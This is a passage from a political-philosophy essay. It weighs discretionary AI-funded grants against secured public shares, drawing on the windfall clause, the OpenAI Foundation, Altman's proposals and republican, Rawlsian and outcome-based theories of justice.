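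AI companies may owe the public something of this sort, because they trained their models on text, pictures and computer code that millions of people had produced, mostly without asking or paying them, and built on research that governments had funded. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Because the authors had a legal claim, Anthropic could not settle it by giving the money to a hospital instead. But the judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, and most people whose writing went into the models have no comparable claim.

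Even a sympathetic court would find it hard to say how much they were owed. The companies' engineers and investors contributed too, and a farmer who has never posted anything online contributed very little. Forst distinguishes people who cause an injustice from people who merely profit from it, and both from people who could stop it. He thinks all of them may have duties, though on different grounds. Someone who bought AI shares last year took nobody's work but may still be profiting from unpaid work. Blunt draws the strongest conclusion, that if an unjust system produces both the poverty and the fortunes that pay for philanthropy, then philanthropy is compensation owed to the system's victims.

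On Allais's (2014) reading, Kant's political philosophy also implies that people who have to meet basic needs through private charity suffer a wrong, however the donor got rich and even if the donor behaves perfectly. *What Properly Belongs to Me* explains this with the example of roads. If all land were private and there were no public roads, you could go nowhere unless a landowner let you. Kant thinks everyone has a right not to be subject to other people's private choices in this way, so the state must provide roads. For the same reason, it must guarantee relief to anyone too poor to live without other people's help. Donors cannot correct the wrong by giving more, because the fault lies in public institutions that left basic needs to private choice.

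If the sole owner had built her machines herself from scrap, she would have taken nothing from the residents, and Kant's doubt about ill-gotten wealth would not apply to her. The residents would still have a claim to a secure income, because they cannot eat unless she chooses to pay them. But this argument supports a claim only to what they need, and they could live on much less than 50,000. To claim the rest, they would have to show that she owed it to them or appeal to some principle about fair shares.

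### The windfall clause and the OpenAI Foundation

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. The required share would rise as a company's profits grew relative to world output. A company that signed early could promise a generous share because it would probably never earn such profits.

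Suppose a clause requires a company to share half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output is $100 trillion and the company makes $2 trillion, it owes half of the second trillion, or $500 billion, which is about $62 for each of eight billion people. If the company made $20 trillion, it would owe $9.5 trillion, or nearly $1,200 each. The clause therefore adds little to anyone's income until a single company's profit is a very large share of world output.

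A company need not sign such a clause. If it did, the clause would be a contract, and a court could enforce it for anyone with rights under it. The intended recipients would not automatically have such rights, so the drafters would have to give them a right to sue or appoint an independent trustee who had to act for them.

OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. If an investor put in $10 million and the stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $4 billion.

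In October 2025 OpenAI replaced these limits with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It will also be entitled to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The public may well benefit from this exchange if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, because the old limits might then have produced little. If its profits become enormous, the public could do worse, since investors now keep gains that the limits would have sent to the non-profit.

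OpenAI's restructuring shows what can happen to a promise when the people it is meant for have no control over it. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they let the restructuring go ahead, so OpenAI did not have unchecked discretion. But hardly anyone else could vote on the new terms or challenge them in court.

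The Foundation has some legally binding rights and duties. It owns its shares, it can appoint and remove the company's directors, and it must use its assets for charitable purposes, a duty the attorneys general can enforce. The $25 billion it said it would spend, first on health and protection against the risks of AI, is a stated plan, and the announcement set no date for spending it. No patient or research group can claim any of the money until the Foundation awards it, so for them it is a discretionary grant. When the Foundation took its new form, its board and the company's had nearly the same members, so the company's directors had little reason to fear being removed.

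Personal pledges leave even more to the donor's discretion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They may well do so, and it would be a great deal of money. But donors who keep such pledges usually still choose the causes, and people who need help cannot insist on receiving any of the money.

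### Shares, computing power and high incomes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more ambitious proposal in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He would tax large companies each year at 2.5 per cent of their market value, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate in cash. A public fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult in the United States. He estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

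The shares could matter more than the amount of money. If a company handed over 2.5 per cent of its shares every year and citizens kept them all, they would own nearly a quarter of it after ten years. If the shares carried votes, citizens would have some influence over the company as well as an income from it. Altman also wanted the law to stop people from selling their future payments, so that nobody could sign away a lifetime's income in one bad month. The scheme is attractive to a republican, but Altman proposed it in an essay, which binds neither Congress nor OpenAI.

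Altman has since suggested that people might receive computing power. In a 2024 interview he imagined that everyone could receive a share of a future model's capacity and use it, sell it or give it away. In *Three Observations* (2025) he raised the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth.

Saunders-Hastings distrusts gifts in kind when donors choose them because they think recipients would waste cash. The right to sell the slice mostly answers that worry, since a person who would rather have groceries can sell it and buy them. But a slice of somebody else's machine is more like a shop voucher than property, because the company could replace the model with a worse one, change the terms of use or close a customer's account. If so many people wanted to sell that the price collapsed, they could no longer get enough for their slices to buy food.

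Elon Musk, who owns a large part of the AI company xAI, told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that AI would bring "universal high income" rather than a basic income. This was a prediction. He did not say how much people would receive, who would pay or under what law, and he did not commit any of his companies to anything.

In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, and governments and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. If a legislature created such a fund and gave each citizen a legal claim to a fixed part of its returns, the claim would be close to a secured share. A fund alone would not be enough. In some years, Alaska's legislators have paid residents less from the state's fund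 than the formula provided.

OpenAI is also helping to design a payment that it would likely make, which is awkward. The company knows more about its own prospects than most legislators do, and its ideas may be good. Saunders-Hastings would ask whether citizens have as much influence over the design as the company does, and they could easily have less.

### How the promises compare

| Promise or proposal | What is binding? | Who sets the amount? | Who can stop it? | Can a recipient enforce it? | Could recipients do without it? |
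|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Nothing until a company signs | The company and the other parties to the contract | The company before signing; afterwards, whoever the contract allows | Only if the contract gives recipients that right | Perhaps not, because it pays only after AI has earned vast profits |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its shareholding and charitable duties, but not the $25 billion plan | Its board | Its board, within its charitable purposes | No, though attorneys general can enforce the duties | Most people could; some patients and grant-holders could not |
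| Altman's equity fund | Nothing | The legislature, through the tax | The legislature | Yes, if the law gives each adult a claim | Yes, while they have other income |
| Shared computing power | Nothing | The company, unless a law sets it | The company that runs the machines | Not as Altman described it | Yes, while they have other income |
| Universal high income | Nothing | Musk named nobody | Musk named nobody | No | Probably not, if it replaced wages |
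| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Nothing | The legislature or the fund's managers | The legislature | Only if the law gives citizens a claim | Yes, while they have other income |

Of these, only the Foundation already has funding, and the people it hopes to help have no right to any of it. Altman's equity fund and the public wealth fund could give people such a right, but only if a legislature acted.

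The last column may matter most. Today nearly everyone could manage without money from an AI company, so a broken promise would disappoint people but not ruin them. That would change if they could no longer earn a living.

### If nobody needs the recipients' work

The worry about bargaining power depends on machines becoming able to do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people can, which may never happen. Machines have replaced many kinds of work before, and people found other kinds. Some people may always prefer a human nurse or teacher. If enough paid work remains, the argument is much weaker.

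But suppose the condition is met. Workers today can bargain because their employer loses output when they stop working. The baker can refuse his apprentice a raise, but he has to bake the bread himself if she walks out. The owner of fully automatic machines loses nothing when people stop working. She doesn't need them as customers either. If the only money the residents have is what she pays them, their spending in her shops just returns her own money to her.

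Governments depend on people too. Suppose a state raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A month-long general strike costs it nearly 7 billion, so ministers have a reason to listen to the strikers. If AI companies later pay 95 billion and wage-earners only 5 billion, the same strike costs about 400 million, and ministers have far more to fear from the companies than from the strikers. A ruler might also be able to use machines in place of the soldiers and police officers whose obedience he once needed.

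*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and markets serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's participation, and that AI could remove that dependence without any sudden seizure of power. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares the danger to that in some oil-rich countries, where rulers can pay for the state without investing in their people. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that might hold this power, similarly argued in January 2026 that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population and might not survive if that need disappeared.

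Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it still has one. People who lose their value as workers may keep their votes, their courts and their habit of objecting, and they would be just as numerous as before. This is a good reason to doubt that they would lose all their power. But votes and courts work only while officials and the powerful obey them. One reason they have obeyed is that a country could not function if its people refused to cooperate, and that reason would disappear if machines did the people's work.

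If the condition is ever met, then, what people secured beforehand will matter a great deal. While AI companies still need workers, customers, land and permits, the public can demand enforceable terms in return. Later it may have little to offer. Even a contract signed in time would protect people only if a court could still make the company pay. Publicly owned machines would protect people in another way. If the sole owner's residents had machines of their own that produced 20 million a year, each resident would have 20,000 even if she stopped paying, and she would know that they needed her much less.

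### Prosperity first

Some philosophers think that what AI could do for people matters far more than who decides it. The philosopher Peter Singer, who judges giving by how much good it does, has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett "the greatest effective altruists in history", as Blunt reports. Admirers credit the Gates Foundation with helping to save 122 million lives. A mother whose child survived because of a vaccine may not care who sits on the foundation's board. If a rich owner of AI could end severe poverty ten years before any parliament would, people would die if that help were delayed to build better institutions.

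In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue that advanced AI could make the world so rich that a small part of the wealth would give everyone an excellent life. They think it would therefore be foolish for people to fight over all of it. They also want everyone alive at the time to get some share of the benefit. On this view, the main danger is that the wealth never comes or that many people are left out.

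Blunt replies to Singer that domination, even by a kind master, is hard to justify to anyone who cares about running her own life. That is true, but a starving person cares about other things first, and refusing her food because the donor was not accountable would be cruel. Need is a good reason to let AI owners give and to accept what they offer.

Even if a minute fraction of the new wealth would be enough for everyone, that is a weak reason to let the owners of AI set the terms. An owner could make that fraction legally enforceable and still keep nearly all of her fortune. She might answer that a fixed promise could stop her from responding to an emergency, but a contract can provide for emergencies and let someone else decide whether there is one. If she refused even that, she would save very little money and would mostly be keeping the power to stop paying.

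## Choosing between a larger grant and a secure share

If it costs an owner almost nothing to bind herself to pay, nobody has to choose between income and security, but the choice is harder when security is expensive. Under the smaller secured share, each resident gets 30,000 a year that no one person can take away. Under the larger grant, each gets 50,000 a year, but the owner could stop it tomorrow. The thirty-year calculation showed that risk alone can decide such a choice, so this comparison assumes that the owner is as reliable as the charter.

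Suppose also that food, rent and medicine cost each resident 8,000 a year, and that the charter's courts and votes may slow the machines more than expected. If they slow the machines badly, everyone gets a secured 10,000, which covers the essentials and little else. If they slow the machines even more, everyone gets 5,000 and goes hungry. The residents control the charter on equal terms in all these cases.

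People who care only about how much the poorest resident receives will prefer the owner's grant to all three secured shares. Strict luck egalitarians have no reason to prefer any of the four arrangements over the others, because everyone's share is equal in each. If they choose the grant, it is because they also care how well people live.

Pettit would choose the secured 30,000 over the grant. If the secured share were only 10,000, he might hesitate, since he thinks people need enough resources to stand up to one another, and a resident with 2,000 left after the essentials could hardly pay a lawyer. If it were 5,000, he could not call either society just. Forst is the least likely to change his verdict, because he denies that a dictatorship that feeds people is more just than a destitute democracy.

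### Non-domination before everything else

The simplest way to weigh non-domination against income is to give non-domination strict priority and compare incomes only when two arrangements involve equal domination. This ranks the secured shares of 30,000, 10,000 and 5,000 in that order, with the grant last.

Few people would accept that residents should starve under a charter when the owner would have fed them. A defender of strict priority can answer that hungry people soon fall under the power of whoever has food, so the 5,000 charter would not keep them free for long. That is true if somebody has food to spare. But if all the residents are equally hungry, nobody can exploit the others, and strict priority still favours the charter.

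The rule also gives odd results when nobody is hungry. Suppose one charter pays each resident 50,000 a year and lets residents change the payments with a single vote, while another pays 30,000 and requires two votes a year apart. The second protects people a little better against a hostile majority. If that small difference counts as less domination, strict priority requires everyone to give up 20,000 a year for it.

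Giving non-domination strict priority does not always favour democratic control either. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Richard Arneson (2019) imagines a state whose unaccountable officials protect people from one another better than any available democracy would. Like Kramer's gentle giant, the officials could interfere with people but are firmly disposed not to. Without them, private bullies would threaten and hurt people. Pettit accepts that domination is worse when the dominator also interferes, so Arneson argues that someone who wants to reduce domination should support the officials. His argument assumes that we can roughly add up different kinds of domination, and that no democracy could control the bullies equally well. The second assumption will often be false, but where it is true, a republican cannot reject the officials just by saying that non-domination comes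 first.

### Basic needs before non-domination

Another rule puts basic needs first, then non-domination, then any further income. The secured 30,000 and 10,000 still rank above the grant, but the secured 5,000 now ranks below it. This ranking probably matches most people's reactions better than strict priority does.

Rawls's theory has a somewhat similar order, although he gives priority to basic liberties rather than non-domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example: he would not let a government exempt college students from a military draft on the grounds that educated civilians will make the economy grow. But he assumes that the society has enough resources to meet everyone's basic needs. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he allows that a principle about basic needs may come before the liberties, at least where people need those things to understand and use their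 liberties.

*A Theory of Justice* allows a society to restrict the liberties themselves only if conditions do not yet allow people to exercise them effectively, and only as far as necessary to bring about conditions in which everyone can. Suppose the residents have an equal vote under the charter but none under the grant. If the charter pays 10,000, Rawls would not let them give up their votes for the extra 40,000. If it pays 5,000, he might, but only while the grant was helping to bring about conditions in which they could both feed themselves and vote.

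An owner who fed everyone forever but never moved towards elections would not meet that condition, and neither would one who made the charter poor by threatening to break the machines. Rawls asks what liberties a society could establish if the political will existed, so the owner's refusal to cooperate would not count as an unfavourable condition. The exception therefore excuses rulers much less than it might seem to, although hungry residents may still have to accept the owner's terms.

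If meeting needs comes first, a tiny difference in the secured share can reverse the choice. Suppose needs are met at 8,000 a year. A secured share of 8,001 is then better than a grant of any size, even 5 million a year, while a secured share of 7,999 is worse than a grant of 50,000. It is hard to believe that 2 a year could matter so much, and setting the line at a different amount would only create the same problem there.

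It is also unclear whether the grant meets the residents' needs, because they eat well every day only as long as the owner keeps paying. If meeting a need means securing it, the grant fails to meet their needs, just as the 5,000 charter does, and the rule does not rank the two failures. Most people would say that hunger is worse than insecurity, at least while the owner keeps paying, but they would be comparing how bad the two are instead of applying a fixed order.

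### A price for domination

Someone who makes such comparisons treats income and freedom from domination as two goods that can be traded against each other. Suppose living under the owner takes away a fraction *d* of what an income is worth to the person who gets it. A grant of *G* is then as good as a secured share of (1 − *d*) × *G*. A fraction works better than a fixed sum because losing 20,000 matters much more to someone with 25,000 than to someone with 100,000.

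If *d* is one-fifth, the owner's grant of 50,000 is as good as a secured 40,000, which is better than all three charters. If *d* is one-half, the grant is as good as a secured 25,000, which is worse than 30,000 but better than 10,000. The grant and the secured 30,000 are equally good when *d* is two-fifths.

| Rule | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-domination first | Secured 30,000 | Secured 10,000 | Secured 5,000 | Grant of 50,000 |
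| Basic needs first, then non-domination | Secured 30,000 | Secured 10,000 | Grant of 50,000 | Secured 5,000 |
| Trade-off, with domination costing one-half | Secured 30,000 | Grant of 50,000 | Secured 10,000 | Secured 5,000 |
| Trade-off, with domination costing one-fifth | Grant of 50,000 | Secured 30,000 | Secured 10,000 | Secured 5,000 |

The trade-off avoids the sudden jump, but it lets a rich enough owner secure a favourable verdict by paying her residents more. If domination halves the value of a grant, any grant above 60,000 outweighs the secured 30,000. Even if domination reduces the value by 85 per cent, a grant of more than 200,000 is enough. A republican will think that she has made her residents richer without making her power over them any more acceptable.

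One remedy is to stop counting income above a certain level. If the ceiling is 50,000 and domination halves the value of a grant, no grant can be worth more than a secured 25,000, so the secured 30,000 is better whatever the owner offers. With a ceiling, the trade-off handles these cases better than either strict order does. But nobody can say exactly what *d*, the fraction of a grant's value that domination removes, should be. A resident who never thinks about the owner might choose one-tenth, while a neighbour who grew up under a tyrant might choose nine-tenths.

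None of these rules accounts for fairness, either. Everyone under the two-district charter has a secured share of at least 40,000, so every rule ranks it above a secured share of 30,000 for everyone. Anyone who objects to the charter's inequality has to add another value and give it a weight too.

### Pettit's case for political justice

Somebody has to choose these weights. Pettit thinks people's share in controlling their institutions has a certain priority over how those institutions divide things up. He notes in *Justice: Social and Political* that the two can compete, because a democracy may reject the theory of social justice you think is correct.

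Part of his case starts from how people defend such a theory. Rawlsians, luck egalitarians and libertarians disagree about fair shares, but they do not usually claim a right to impose their theories on everyone else. A luck egalitarian who objects to the two-district charter writes articles to persuade people. When she publicly recommends equal payments, she treats her readers as people who can decide the matter. It would be strange for her to add that the owner should impose equal payments even if the readers rejected them. So anyone who argues publicly about fair shares already seems to accept that the public should have the final decision.

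This is a good argument against philosophers who want to skip the public and put their theories into effect. It is less effective against a philosopher who writes privately to the owner, because he too makes a recommendation and treats his reader as able to decide. To rule this out, Pettit needs a reason why arguments about justice should go to everyone who will live with the result. His view that nobody should have to live at another's mercy gives him one, but then his argument depends mostly on that view.

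Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that political justice is worth any loss of welfare. Suppose the residents vote on whether to live under the grant or under the 10,000 charter. Pettit's argument explains why they should decide, but it doesn't show that they should choose the charter. If they choose the grant and can reverse their decision, the owner no longer has complete discretion. If they can't reverse it, they have voted to have a master. Pettit would object to that, but the fact that philosophers only make recommendations doesn't show whether having a master is worse than losing 40,000 a year.

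The argument also concerns disagreements between theories, but some of what the residents might lose does not depend on theory. A mother who cannot afford medicine for her child under the 5,000 charter can tell that something has gone badly wrong without a disputed account of fair shares.

### When people disagree about what justice is

In *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, Laura Valentini starts from the idea that a just society treats its members with equal respect, which means following rules that all of them could accept as rational people in charge of their own lives. She thinks few people would call a society fully just if a wise sovereign ruled it, even if he distributed resources equitably. But in her view, whether justice itself requires democracy depends on how people disagree about justice.

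Suppose all the residents think a just policy is one that maximizes average welfare, and they disagree only about whether a tax would do that. Valentini calls this thin disagreement, because the residents agree about what would make a claim about justice true. An expert could settle it, much as friends in a hurry to leave a restaurant might let the best mathematician split the bill. Democracy would then be useful at most as a means, for instance to stop the experts from abusing their power.

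In a thick disagreement, people also disagree about what would make such a claim true. One resident may look to God's commands, another to average welfare and a third to Rawls's principles. They cannot agree on an expert, because the first might choose a priest and the third a philosopher. If the owner imposes her own answer, she treats the dispute as if it were already settled in favor of one reasonable view. Valentini concludes that equal respect requires people to discuss the matter and then vote on equal terms. She thinks real political disagreements are often thick.

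If justice requires the difference principle, it seems odd that justice should also give people a right to vote against it. Valentini replies that nobody may simply impose the principle when people reasonably disagree about whether equal respect requires it. A majority can still make a mistake, but those who lose the vote had the same say as everyone else.

But Valentini also holds that basic rights, including a right to subsistence, limit what majorities may decide. These rights and democracy both take priority over disputed claims about fair shares. The charters that pay 30,000 and 10,000 can satisfy both democracy and the right to subsistence. The grant is undemocratic, and the 5,000 charter violates the right to subsistence, at least if the residents have no other way to feed themselves. Both are unacceptable under her theory, which, like the rule about needs, gives the residents no basis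 for choosing between them if they have no other options.

Valentini's view also makes the case against the owner depend on the residents' opinions. If they all agreed about what justice is and the owner knew best how to achieve it, Valentini would have no objection in principle to the owner's power. Republicans would still object, as they would to the kindly master.

### Judging rulers by their results

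Arneson denies that people have a basic right to a say in government. His *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2004) begins with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, that "things belong to people who are good for them". In a passage that Valentini quotes, he applies a similar idea to political power, holding that people have a right to it only as far as giving it to them produces the best results overall. He supports democracy because he thinks it usually produces better results than the alternatives.

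Arneson illustrates his view with five strangers roped together on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and two are beginners who ask for an equal vote on the route. Arneson thinks the experienced climbers should decide, because the beginners' votes would put everyone in greater danger. He thinks this would hold even if the mountain were so high that the climbers would spend the rest of their lives coming down.

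Valentini could agree with Arneson about the mountain. All five climbers want to get down safely and disagree only about how, so their disagreement is thin. Citizens also disagree about which aims to pursue. Arneson's example is therefore a better guide to political questions where people share an aim, such as keeping everyone fed, than to those where they do not.

It also supports the owner less than it first seems to. If she understands the machines better than anyone else, that is a reason to let her run them, but not to let her stop the payments, just as a guide can choose the route without being allowed to cut the rope. Someone who judges power by its results should ask which of her powers produces the extra 20,000. If the residents could leave her in charge of the machines and still make her pay, they could have both the income and the security.

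Perhaps the owner will work hard only if nobody can bind her. Arneson would then have a strong reason to prefer her grant to the secured 30,000, unless something else made its results worse. He accepts that experts may make better laws and still leave people with worse lives, because voting can encourage public spirit and cooperation. Residents who have had no say for forty years may also be unable to make decisions when the owner dies.

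Arneson allows that results can be judged by more than income or happiness, including by how equally people stand to one another, and he points out that democracies can do badly by that standard. For much of the twentieth century, Northern Ireland had elections and a stable Protestant majority, and he suggests that such a majority could use its votes to keep Catholics in a lower position. If domination counts among the results, Arneson's approach becomes a form of the trade-off, and the choice between the grant and the secured share depends on how heavily domination counts. If it doesn't count, then Arneson, like anyone else with an outcome view, has no reason to prefer the equal secured share to the grant when their results are the same.

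### Taking the money without approving of the power

A resident can take the grant without believing that the owner has any right to her position, just as a prisoner can eat prison food without endorsing his sentence. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and then agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thinks this could be an improvement, although slavery remains unjust and the states should go on to abolish it. A captive could be glad of the treaty without conceding that anyone may own him.

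Arneson's shipwreck example is another case where cooperating with those in charge doesn't mean approving of their power. Refugees are drowning near a beach, and only a few of the sunbathers know how to organise a rescue. Arneson argues that the other sunbathers must follow the orders of those few, because otherwise people will drown. By the same reasoning, he thinks people should cooperate with an undemocratic government if no other kind could keep order. But he denies that competence gives anyone a right to rule. If the residents would starve without the owner's grant, they may have good reason to help her distribute it while still wanting to take away her power over it.

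The residents would concede much more if, at the owner's request, they signed a statement that the money was a gift and that they would never ask for a charter. Someone in urgent need could hardly be blamed for signing, but the signature would help the owner later. The residents should try to take the money without accepting such terms, and say publicly that they still want a charter.

Accepting the grant could make a charter harder to win. People who live comfortably on the owner's money have less reason to campaign and more to lose if she takes offence. They may neglect their potato fields and forget how to run their old shops, so a threat to stop paying becomes more frightening every year. Some will feel grateful and think it rude to ask for more.

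But poor people also find it hard to campaign. A resident with 50,000 can take a day off to attend a meeting, pay for legal advice and print leaflets. People may also come to regard a regular payment as theirs. Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but they still receive smaller ones, so a widespread expectation can lead people to keep demanding a payment without ensuring that they get it.

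Much depends on what the residents do with the money. If each of the 1,000 puts 10,000 a year into a fund they control together, after five years they will have 50 million, enough to pay everyone 10,000 a year for another five years if the owner stopped paying. But if she owns all the shops as well as the machines, she can refuse to sell them anything, and their savings will be worth very little. They would do better to buy land, tools and machines of their own while she is still willing to sell.
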